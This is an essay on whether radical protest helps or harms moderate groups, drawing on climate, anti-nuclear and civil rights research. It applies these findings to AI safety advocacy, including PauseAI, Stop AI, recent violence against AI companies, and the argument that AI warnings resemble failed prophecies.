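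COP27, the United Nations climate summit, is an obvious candidate, since it put climate change in the news from 6 to 18 November. It might also explain the link itself, because people who followed climate news more closely that fortnight could have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that these people should also have become keener on climate policies. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown did not (the association was slightly negative and not significant). This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because general attention to the climate may help a well-known charity more easily than it changes anyone's view of a policy. The survey also asked people about both groups together, which could have sharpened the contrast between them, as it may have done in the laboratory.

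The average result for climate policies may hide opposite reactions. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, but less support among those who identified with it weakly. This pattern was significant when the researchers compared people's overall levels of awareness (P < 0.001) but not when they looked at changes over the fortnight (P = 0.14), so the protests themselves may not have caused it.

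Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab later wrote in Big Issue that hearing about the protest had increased people's support for the moderate group. The survey supports a weaker claim, that hearing about the protest was associated with increased support and is a plausible cause of it.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined Just Stop Oil's whole campaign, from 2022 to 2025, in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. Two of the three have belonged to other climate groups that practise civil disobedience, but their conclusions are not flattering to Just Stop Oil. They think "the jury is still out" on whether the group helped or harmed moderates.

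People may be aware of a protest group without knowing what it wants. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. People had learned the group's name, and presumably its tactics, from news coverage. Only about 14% of newspaper articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. Most articles quoted the activists in April 2022, but that proportion had roughly halved by June 2023, and more articles quoted members of the public and affected businesses, who were overwhelmingly negative.

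Just Stop Oil's unpopularity did not spread to its cause. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group in 2023, while 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue, and worry about the climate stayed high throughout the campaign. Opinion did shift on banning new oil and gas licences. More people supported a ban than opposed it in May 2023, but by July more opposed it, and by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary swing to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security. Conservative voters had changed their minds the most, and few people knew that the ban was Just Stop Oil's demand.

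The legal damage may be greater. The government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher restrictions on protest, and these can also affect groups that never block roads. In a 2023 survey, only 29% of people favoured prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general. In a 2024 poll, most people approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. The questions differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that dislike of a group can lead people to accept rules they would reject in the abstract. So far, police have mostly used the new powers against Just Stop Oil itself.

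Other recent evidence does not settle whether moderates gain. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which disruptive tactics put people off the activists without reducing support for the wider movement. The large French experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that such tactics reduced support for climate policies and did not help moderates. The German study of news and reader comments found that the effects depended on the audience and mostly faded. The British survey is compatible with a small benefit to a moderate group, but no other field study has clearly confirmed it.

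### Seabrook and the Clamshell Alliance

The evidence from the anti-nuclear movement is almost entirely narrative. It comes from historians, participants and one anthropological study, and nobody surveyed the same people before and after the protests. It is still useful because it shows in detail how moderates and radicals separated.

Local groups had fought the planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, through hearings and legal challenges since it was proposed in 1969. In spring 1976 several coastal towns voted against it, but federal regulators approved construction that June. Some opponents then formed the Clamshell Alliance, which planned to stop the plant by occupying the site. Police arrested 18 of its members on 1 August and 180 on 22 August. On 30 April 1977 about 1,800 people walked onto the site. The state arrested more than 1,400 of them and held many in National Guard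 armouries for up to two weeks.

The Clamshell Alliance was more radical than the lawyers and expert witnesses who had opposed the plant before it, but it was strict about nonviolence. Members trained for occupations, told the police their plans in advance and talked to the officers who dragged them away. The governor, Meldrim Thomson, still accused them of having secret and violent plans. *Taking Direct Action*, the Alliance's own history, says that members met him and asked for information about anyone who intended violence, and he offered none. It claims that this improved the Alliance's credibility but gives no independent evidence.

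The 1977 arrests made the Alliance famous. In *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, Downey (1986) writes that activists elsewhere founded about three dozen similar groups within a year, and that by 1979 "anti-nuclear" had become "virtually synonymous" with direct action. If that is right, the radical part of the movement had come to stand for all of it, which is what assimilation would look like outside a laboratory. But Downey did not measure whether people thought better or worse of the legal campaigners as a result.

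The split began with an argument over whether to cut the tall fences the company had put around the site. Some members wanted to cut them during a large occupation planned for June 1978. Others thought this would break the rule against damaging property, provoke the police and lose local support. While members were still arguing and no fence had been cut, several residents who had offered their land for camping withdrew, saying they feared violence from the police, the occupiers or both. The proposal to cut fences may not have been their only reason, since thousands of strangers were also due to arrive.

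New Hampshire's attorney general, Tom Rath, then offered the Alliance a legal rally on the site. He knew its members were divided and made decisions slowly, by consensus. The coordinating committee accepted without waiting for every local group to agree. About 20,000 people came to the rally, far more than had ever occupied the site, but many members felt betrayed.

The members most disappointed by the Clamshell Alliance's decision to cancel its 1978 occupation formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. In October 1979 about 2,000 people pulled down fences, and police drove them back with tear gas, batons and fire hoses. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* says that this time people saw the state's behaviour more favourably than the demonstrators'. The order of events suggests that the radicals were not to blame for the Alliance's decline, because it had already lost much of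 its unity and credibility when it cancelled the occupation.

Steven Barkan argued in 1979 that such disputes came from the movement's limited resources, especially its limited ability to cause disruption. Downey thought beliefs mattered more, because members saw the Alliance as a community of equals, which made consensus and civil disobedience part of its identity and hard to give up when they stopped working. He based this on five trips to New England, later interviews with former members of the Clamshell and a similar alliance in New York, and minutes he had found. This is good evidence about why activists quarrelled, but it can't show what the public thought of them.

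The fate of the Seabrook plant does not show who was effective either. The company cancelled one of the two reactors and went bankrupt in 1987. The other reactor opened in 1990, 11 years late and at more than six times the original price. In the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), the historian Tom Wellock credits the occupation with bringing the nuclear issue to national attention. However, the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 and rising construction costs would have hurt the industry anyway. Berglund and colleagues cite a statistical study of American ecology, anti-nuclear and peace protest between 1977 and 1995, which found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion and political allies were already favourable.

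### Movements with an armed wing

Because any single movement may be an exception, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in a 2015 study. The campaigns had very large aims, such as overthrowing a government or ending an occupation, and some took place alongside an armed group fighting for the same cause. Chenoweth and Schock found that these armed groups had no general direct effect on whether campaigns succeeded, but their detailed case studies included examples of both help and harm.

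An average effect of zero can therefore hide real effects that cancel out. The finding also covers only armed radical flanks. An armed group can frighten a government into concessions or give it an excuse to shoot protesters, and neither has much to do with whether the public finds moderates reasonable. Chenoweth and Schock measured whether campaigns won, which may depend more on an army's loyalty than on public opinion.

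In an earlier study of 53 American protest groups, the sociologist William Gamson found that those willing to use violence tended to be more successful. But he suggested that violence might work only where the public did not regard it as especially deviant. His cases also ended in 1945, before television could broadcast riots nationwide.

### Radicals as a result of success or failure

In all of these studies, the moderates' success may have produced the radicals. A winning movement attracts money and new members, some of whom want to go further, so income and radical activity can rise together even if donors aren't responding to the radicals. This could explain part of what Haines found, since the moderates' income started to grow early.

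Failure can produce radicals too, as it did at Seabrook. People chose to occupy the site after hearings and town votes had failed, and the most radical of them broke away when the Alliance seemed to have given up. When radicals join a campaign that is already in trouble, a historian who compares it with more successful campaigns may wrongly blame them for its defeat. Such comparisons can therefore make radicals look either more helpful or more harmful than they were, depending on why they appeared.

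Support for moderate and radical groups may also rise for the same reason. Berglund and colleagues note that public concern can make a movement grow, even though the movement may appear to have caused the concern. Greater concern about the climate could bring more members to Friends of the Earth and more volunteers to Just Stop Oil in the same year.

Better study designs reduce these problems but don't remove them. The rainfall Wasow used had nothing to do with whether the civil rights movement was succeeding, so reverse causation is unlikely to explain his result, but he measured votes for a party rather than support for a moderate group. The Just Stop Oil survey measured support for a moderate group and questioned the same people about ten days apart, which left little time for a slow trend to distort the results. However, it couldn't separate the effect of the blockade from that of the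 climate summit. No study seems to have combined a source of variation as independent as rainfall with a direct measure of support for a moderate group.

### When a radical flank is said to help

Scholars have proposed several conditions that make moderates more likely to benefit. Most of these come from reasoning and case histories, and few have been tested directly.

One condition is that outsiders can clearly tell the moderates from the radicals. In 2002, the political scientist Devashree Gupta described the logic with a simple game in which the moderates decide whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and then the authorities decide whether to make concessions. If the authorities refuse, the outcome depends on whether they are strong enough to suppress the movement.

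| | Authorities concede | Strong authorities refuse | Weak authorities refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates keep their distance | Moderates gain, radicals lose | Both lose | Radicals gain, moderates lose |
| Moderates do not | Both gain | Both lose | Both gain |

When moderates keep their distance from radicals, the authorities can reward the moderates alone, which may make the authorities more willing to concede. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply company Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples could ask the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help because the two organisations were obviously separate. But distance is also risky for moderates in Gupta's game. If the authorities refuse to concede and are too weak to suppress the movement, the radicals take it over and the moderates lose.

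A radical group may also need to stay within the public's moral limits to help moderates. Climate Matters, drawing on a review by Chamberlain and Madsen, reports that moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the group, as long as people understand its concerns and do not think it has crossed a moral line, for example by hurting someone. The line varies between countries. The communication researcher Hendrik Meyer suggests that blocking roads in Germany, where the car is a "sacred cow", may offend people as much as violence does elsewhere.

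Radicals are also thought to help moderates more when their movement already has momentum. If change already looks likely, a government may grant the moderates' demands sooner to calm the radicals. This is plausible but very hard to test. A movement with momentum would probably have won something anyway, so radicals who join it will look helpful even if they make no difference.

Low polarisation should help because opponents in a divided country have more to gain from linking moderates to radicals. The Conservative energy secretary Grant Shapps called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", although Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had called the group "pathetic". The German study fits this explanation, since readers of left-leaning and right-leaning sites at first reacted in opposite ways. The pattern in the British survey also fits, though it was too weak to prove much. None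 of these studies tested the explanation directly by comparing a polarised country with an unpolarised one.

The last condition is timing. Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in 2004 that radicals help most at the height of a movement, before it has won concessions, and can damage the moderates' image during its decline. The civil rights movement seems to fit, because it won its major laws in 1964 and 1965, before voters reacted against riots. But the earlier protests were also mostly peaceful and many of the later ones were not, so violence could explain the pattern equally well. The Seabrook protests don't help separate timing from violence either, because the protesters who tore down the fences in 1979 were more aggressive than the earlier occupiers and also came too late to save a united movement.

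## Whether the findings on protest movements apply to AI

A radical flank shares the moderates' goals but demands more or uses more aggressive methods. Most AI enthusiasts want the opposite of what Geoffrey Hinton or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants. Strictly speaking, enthusiasts such as a church of AI or Marc Andreessen are therefore not a radical flank of the people who warn about AI, but of the AI industry, if of any group.

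Contrast with enthusiasts who look forward to humanity's replacement could help AI companies as much as it helps the people who want to restrain them. Someone who has just heard such an enthusiast may find an ordinary AI executive reassuring. During a dispute over handing decisions to AI, Sam Altman said that people should run the future. That remark sounds better next to somebody who disagrees with it.

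Enthusiasts and people who warn about AI risk agree that superintelligence may be possible. People who think the enthusiasts are cranks have a reason to doubt this claim, no matter who makes it. They may also decide that cranks should not be left unsupervised with a powerful technology, and support stricter rules. Enthusiasts could therefore reduce belief in the warning while increasing support for regulation, and a study that measured only one of these effects would be misleading.

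The wording of a poll question may matter a great deal. Hinton and Ray Kurzweil belong to the same group if a pollster asks about "people who believe in superintelligence", but Kurzweil can only serve as a comparison if the question is about people who want to slow AI down.

### Four kinds of speaker

Enthusiasts are also only one kind of extreme speaker in the debate. The table sorts the others by which side an audience is likely to associate them with and by whether their words or their actions are extreme. The last column gives the effect expected from research on other movements. In that research, radical tactics sometimes helped moderates slightly, and radical demands had almost no effect.

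| Speaker | Whose side the audience puts them on | Words or tactics | Expected effect on the people who warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who want superintelligence soon | The industry's, unless the audience lumps together everyone who believes in superintelligence | Words | Little change in support, but perhaps less belief that superintelligence is possible |
| Campaigners who want development stopped | The side of those who warn | Mostly words, though a few block doors | Almost none from the demands; a small, unreliable gain from the blockades, perhaps with less support for policies |
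| Sects with AI doctrines | Either side, depending on the doctrine | Mostly words | Guilt by association among people who know little about AI, otherwise little |
| People who use or threaten violence | The side of those who warn, if they say they fear extinction | Tactics | Uncertain, with harm more likely once somebody gets hurt |

The research applies least clearly to the first row, because the experiments on radical flanks all paired a moderate group with an extreme group that shared its cause, and none paired it with an extreme opponent. The second row matches the research most closely, because campaigners for a ban and researchers who want modest safety measures belong to the same movement.

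People inside that movement already use the same terms. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls MIRI and the protest group PauseAI "radicals" because they demand costly restrictions on AI development. He calls himself a moderate because he looks for cheap precautions that AI companies might adopt. A commenter on his post pointed out that holding moderate beliefs is different from using moderate strategies. PauseAI is radical only in what it demands, since its methods are mild.

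### Enthusiasts who confirm the warning

Some very senior people in AI have said they would not mind if machines replaced humanity. This weakens a common objection to the warning, which is that nobody would knowingly build a machine that might do so. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark recalls hearing Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argue with Elon Musk at a party. Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in evolution. When Musk worried about what would happen to people, Page accused him of speciesism, an unfair preference for one's own species.

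In a public talk in 2023, Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that succession from humans to AI was inevitable and that "we should not resist" it, while granting that AI could displace people from existence. He was rejecting the warning about AI risk, or at least the idea that anyone should act on it. But a listener who hadn't believed AI researchers could be so relaxed about human extinction might come away more worried.

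Such remarks could persuade people because of who makes them. Listeners tend to discount a claim that suits the speaker's purpose, and neither Page nor Sutton was asking for regulation, so nobody can suspect them of exaggerating the danger to get it. Musk has said that the argument with Page was one reason he helped found OpenAI. But he was already worried about AI before the party, and his worry led to another company trying to build AGI.

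The remarks support only the claim that people with influence over AI might not try to keep humans in charge. They are not evidence that superintelligence is possible, and someone who thinks it is a fantasy will conclude that Page and Sutton are mistaken too. Page's view also reached the public mostly through Tegmark and Musk, who disagreed with him. The journalist Jasmine Sun expects the opposite effect in politics. She thinks people who welcome AI replacing humans make it harder to get anything done. She and Tegmark could both be right, since a senator might find Sutton's remark alarming and still want to avoid the subject.

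No published experiment seems to have tested this possibility, although it would be easy to test. Researchers could show some participants Sutton's remark and others a neutral one by him, then give everyone the same warning and compare how much each group believed it.

AI enthusiasts may also help create anti-tech extremists. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If so, techno-utopian talk could indirectly damage warnings about AI risk by provoking a few people into violence that the public then associates with those warnings. However, this is expert opinion, and the cases of violence so far do not have one simple cause.

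### The book and the protest groups

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is a superintelligence made with anything like present methods. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building it. The treaty would ban publishing research on more powerful AI methods and keeping more than a handful of the most advanced AI chips outside international monitoring. Governments would have to be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

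Yudkowsky had already called for that last measure in *Time* magazine in 2023, and opponents have emphasized it. It is hard to classify as either words or tactics. Yudkowsky and Soares use mild tactics, such as writing, lecturing and lobbying, but one of the things they lobby for is the use of force by states. The radical groups in the experiments on agendas asked for nothing comparable, so the finding that radical agendas barely affect moderates may not extend to this book.

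The book has not stopped some public figures from listening to its authors. Senator Bernie Sanders met them at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The science presenter Hank Green, who has interviewed one of them, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*) that he takes their view seriously, although he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Two cases are weak evidence, and neither shows whether more cautious researchers gained or lost anything.

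PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. It forbids its members to break the law, and its protests are small. The largest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Most people in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, but few people know PauseAI, and a little-known group can't do much to help or harm anyone else's reputation.

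Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI because PauseAI did not allow civil disobedience (Farahn Morgan, *Inside the AI resistance*, 2026). Stop AI demands a permanent worldwide ban on AGI and superintelligence. Its members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices and chained the doors shut, and one of their banners read "AI Will Kill Us All". This makes it the closest AI equivalent to Just Stop Oil. One of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail in August 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors, and IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

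In September 2025 Reichstadter sat outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic and refused food for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. A hunger strike is extreme, but it blocks nobody's way and threatens nobody else. The experiments on radical tactics included nothing like a hunger strike, so they are a poor guide to how the public sees one.

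### Threats and killings

In November 2025 Kirchner walked out of a Stop AI meeting. According to Morgan, Kirchner was frustrated that the group was moving away from its message about extinction. He came back to ask for access to the group's money, and when it refused, he hit its new leader, Matthew Hall, several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared.

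A member of Stop AI then called the police to say that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies. On 21 November OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. According to an internal message quoted in WIRED's report *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

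Both protest groups condemned violence at once, and PauseAI added that it had no connection with Kirchner or with Stop AI. Some critics gave this distinction little weight. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* treated the case as a problem with warnings of catastrophe in general, which is an instance of assimilation. The evidence for that reading is mixed. Kirchner's friends said that he was under great stress and consumed by the fear that AI would harm his sister, which suggests that the warnings did affect him, but the people who raised the alarm about him had heard the same warnings.

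The Zizians, a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota, are harder to classify. LaSota once belonged to the same Bay Area circles as many of MIRI's supporters. The group's beliefs mix fear of AI with radical veganism and unusual theories about decision-making and the mind. News reports have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025: two of its own associates, the parents of one associate, a landlord in California, and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. None of the six died because of work on AI. LaSota had fallen out with the mainstream safety organisations long before, and in 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest against one of those organisations.

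The Zizians are a sect that shares a history with the people who warn about AI risk, but it regards them as enemies and apparently killed for other reasons. This history gives little reason to think worse of Hinton, but few readers know it, and a short description makes the link look closer than it is. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, an article for security professionals, lists the Zizians, threats against data centres, and attacks on figures such as Altman as signs of growing anti-tech extremism. It also cautions that anti-tech extremism is not a single ideology.

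The attack on Altman is the most serious violence so far that someone has explicitly linked to extinction. Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a document he was carrying, "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he also wrote of "our impending extinction".

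Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported from a July hearing. Illness and ideas can both contribute to an attack, so psychosis would not settle whether the warnings influenced him.

An opponent looking for links to the rest of the movement could find several. Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years, and a blog in his name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally". Stop AI, which reporters also questioned, said it was committed to nonviolence and had removed both of its founders in 2025, as Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported.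 (Morgan's account is that Reichstadter left after internal disputes.)

Other people did not connect the attack with AI safety. Transformer collected comments from Instagram and Reddit that cheered it, including one asking where to contribute to the suspect's bail. These users seem to have seen the attack as a blow against a billionaire, much as others reacted when Luigi Mangione was accused of killing the head of a health insurance company in 2024. A handful of comments can't establish what the public thought, but they show that an audience may associate a violent person with a cause that neither the companies nor the safety researchers had in mind.

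Opposition to AI has more than one source, as Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) pointed out after the attack. Four days before the attack, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". *Beyond Misuse*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, discusses the two attacks together and suggests that hostility to AI may be producing grievances that fit no familiar ideology. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that intruders had left graffiti urging people to "burn the data centers". As attacks with different motives multiply, the public may come to associate them more with general anger at technology companies than with warnings about superintelligence.

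No published survey seems to have asked the same people about AI safety groups before and after any of these events. The closest evidence is Omar Wasow's study of the 1960s, which found that violent protest shifted public attention from civil rights to crime. The officials quoted in the federal press release on the Altman attack likewise spoke about terrorism and law enforcement, not about whether AI is dangerous. But Wasow studied hundreds of riots, and a few attacks by isolated people may not have a comparable effect.

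### Whether to build a popular movement

Two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, the policy writer Anton Leicht urged people worried about AI not to build a mass movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that a movement would risk their two assets, the respect that experts enjoy and the public's existing sympathy for regulation.

Experts risk being discredited by their association with protesters. Few people know the arguments about AI safety in detail, so a protest may be the first and most memorable thing they learn about it, and opponents will attribute the protesters' worst mistakes to everyone. Leicht knows the research on radical flanks and accepts that moderates can benefit if the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. He thinks this separation is very unlikely in AI because the same donors may fund both.

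Public support could lose credibility if it looked manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks they did so because opposition to the ban looked genuine. If campaigners had spent the previous year organising that opposition with money from a few wealthy donors, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as a fake grassroots campaign.

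Leicht also expects a movement to drift. Useful safety policies change as the technology changes, and a crowd cannot revise its demands as easily as a small group of specialists can. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would by now be asking for something unworkable. Members also cannot see the risk of extinction fall as they could see road deaths fall, so they would have no obvious sign that a change of plan was working. Causes that are easier to campaign on would take over. He prefers narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as the youth organisation Encode.

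His critics reply that the quiet approach has already failed. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the industry's political committees have raised many millions of dollars. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will respond to whichever organised groups turn up, and that AI safety researchers' concerns "will be left out" if they avoid politics. Social Change Lab made a similar case in Waging Nonviolence (2025), noting that resistance to AI was still scattered and local, with no common cause like the climate movement's.

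Some supporters of protest add that radicals make people more receptive to moderates, so a campaigner who fails to win a ban may still make a testing law look reasonable. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab is more guarded. She says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that radicals can raise interest in a subject so that "all boats rise", but that violence can leave a whole movement "tarnished". Her example of success is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked it, but moderate groups working on home insulation then made progress. As with the other historical cases, nobody knows how the moderate groups would have done without the radical one.

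The two sides disagree partly about values, but several of their factual claims can be tested, and researchers have tested some of them on other movements.

Leicht's claim that moderates need to look distinct has some support. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. But this only partly supports his argument, because it suggests that moderates can create the distinction themselves by speaking up. The Center for AI Safety did so when it parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". He later said that he regretted the wording. The Austrian experiment can't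 show whether distancing still works when moderates and radicals share donors.

The claim that radicals make audiences more receptive to moderates has weaker support. Some experiments on climate and animal rights groups found small gains for moderates, but a large French survey found no such gain and less support for climate policies. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment with AI groups. Until someone does, it would be rash to defend a blockade on the grounds that it helps moderates.

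Leicht's prediction of drift seems fairly accurate so far. Under Hall, Stop AI began to talk about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons as well as extinction, and Kaufmyn told Morgan that for her the cause was "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist". At the London march in early 2026, described in Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a PauseAI organiser spoke about autonomous weapons. McCoy and Sherman would call this success, since they want a coalition of people with different worries. Some evidence supports them. When Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI in March 2026, extinction made them least willing to act. A movement that talks only about extinction may keep its focus but stay small.

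Another premise is out of date. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of the protests against genetically modified crops, concluded that a campaign to pause AI would struggle because it lacked political allies. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, could name Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders among the supporters of a joint declaration on AI policy. Many of these allies do not share the fear of extinction, so they may not support a ban on superintelligence. But such a broad alliance should make it harder for either party to dismiss the whole subject as the other party's obsession.

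The claim about astroturf is untested, and so is the most important part of the claim about guilt by association. The experiments on radical flanks asked members of the public what they thought of moderate groups, while Leicht is worried about legislators and officials. Legislators and officials may know the groups well enough to tell them apart, as Shlegeris's audience of AI company staff presumably can. Even then, they may avoid a moderate group because an opponent could use its connection to a radical one against them.

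## Whether resemblance to a religion is a reason to doubt the warnings

An official who avoids AI safety groups because of the company they keep may only be protecting a career. Some critics have a more respectable reason to stay away. They think the resemblance between warnings about AI and religious prophecy, which Robert Geraci's work describes, is itself evidence against the warnings. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

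1. Warnings about AI resemble millenarian prophecies.
2. Such prophecies have always failed.
3. Warnings about AI therefore deserve little belief.

### The argument from failed prophecy

In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) made the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about AI. He imagined a stranger who announces that God is coming to earth, in perhaps 20 years or perhaps 200. The stranger says that people will live in heaven on earth if they prepare, and will all die or worse if they don't. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment had this form. Every earlier claim of the kind had been wrong, so he gave such arguments a weight "very close to zero". Surveys of experts who already belonged to the worried community would do little to change his mind, since anyone who had trusted the experts behind earlier prophecies would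 have been misled.

Many predictions of the end of the world have failed. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls that Archbishop Wulfstan of York told the English in 1014, after years of Viking raids, that the world was "nearing the end".

The argument also has a secular version, which is harder to answer. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor sets aside religious prophecies because they promise a permanent utopia brought about by Christ, not destruction by technology. He looks instead at technological fears since 1918: bombers, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. He thinks most of them developed the same way. Serious thinkers described something that would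 end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argued, on shakier assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists dropped the caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public lost interest, though nobody had refuted the predictions. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits, but argues that because people want such stories, readers should insist on an argument with no missing steps.

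Sigal Samuel complains in Vox that the missing steps are hard to find. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, was persuaded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, then by the case for AI as a "normal technology", and could not hold both in mind at once. She concluded that each was a worldview whose assumptions, evidence, methods of prediction and values support one another, so a reader may not notice if one of them is faulty. This is a fair description of reading the book. But it applies to both sides, so it is a reason to examine the parts of each worldview, not a reason to prefer the reassuring one.

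Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that the book they criticise is not full of evidence, though its title would lead a reader to expect that. They have an interest in the matter, since they say critics tell them that their company's work will destroy the world. That interest doesn't make them wrong, and the people they criticise would also want their claims judged on the merits.

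### When the source of a claim matters

The standard reply is that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of the benzene ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves, regardless of how he thought of it.

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker quarrelled partly over this point. Alexander, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, accused Pinker of spreading the idea that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that the accusation puzzled him and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He still called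 most of the catastrophe scenarios "preposterous". Both men therefore agree that critics should address the idea rather than the person, but they disagree about whether Pinker had done so.

The rule has an important exception for people who can't assess the argument themselves. A patient who can't read the clinical trials for a medicine relies on the doctor's judgement, and so has good reason to ask how the doctor formed it. Most people are in that position with AI. They believe or doubt the warning largely because of who gives it, so evidence that the speaker reasons like a prophet is relevant to them. It matters much less to someone who can follow the argument step by step and look for mistakes directly. Briggs's argument has some force against the people he was addressing, who believed in the danger because clever friends did.

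### The choice of comparison

The second premise, that such prophecies always fail, depends on which prophecies are counted as similar. A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate a probability. Briggs's class contains claims that a godlike being is coming and that people will flourish or perish depending on how they prepare. Every claim in that class has failed except the one about AI, which is still in dispute.

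People who replied to Briggs proposed comparing the AI warnings with a wider class of strange-sounding claims that the world is about to change drastically, some of which have come true. A physicist in 1942 could have warned that atomic weapons were coming. A doctor in January 2020 could have warned that a new virus might kill millions. In 1519 a messenger told the Aztec ruler that pale strangers had landed on the coast, and within a few years a small force with better weapons, local allies and new diseases had destroyed the empire. The Aztec case also matches the content of the AI warning better than any prophecy does, since it involves a technologically superior newcomer whose aims the locals did not know.

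But it is easy to pick out correct warnings in hindsight, and nobody has counted all the false alarms in the wider class. None of the three cases was an extinction, either. The 1942 case counts as correct only if the warning was that the bomb would arrive, since the bomb has not so far wiped out humanity.

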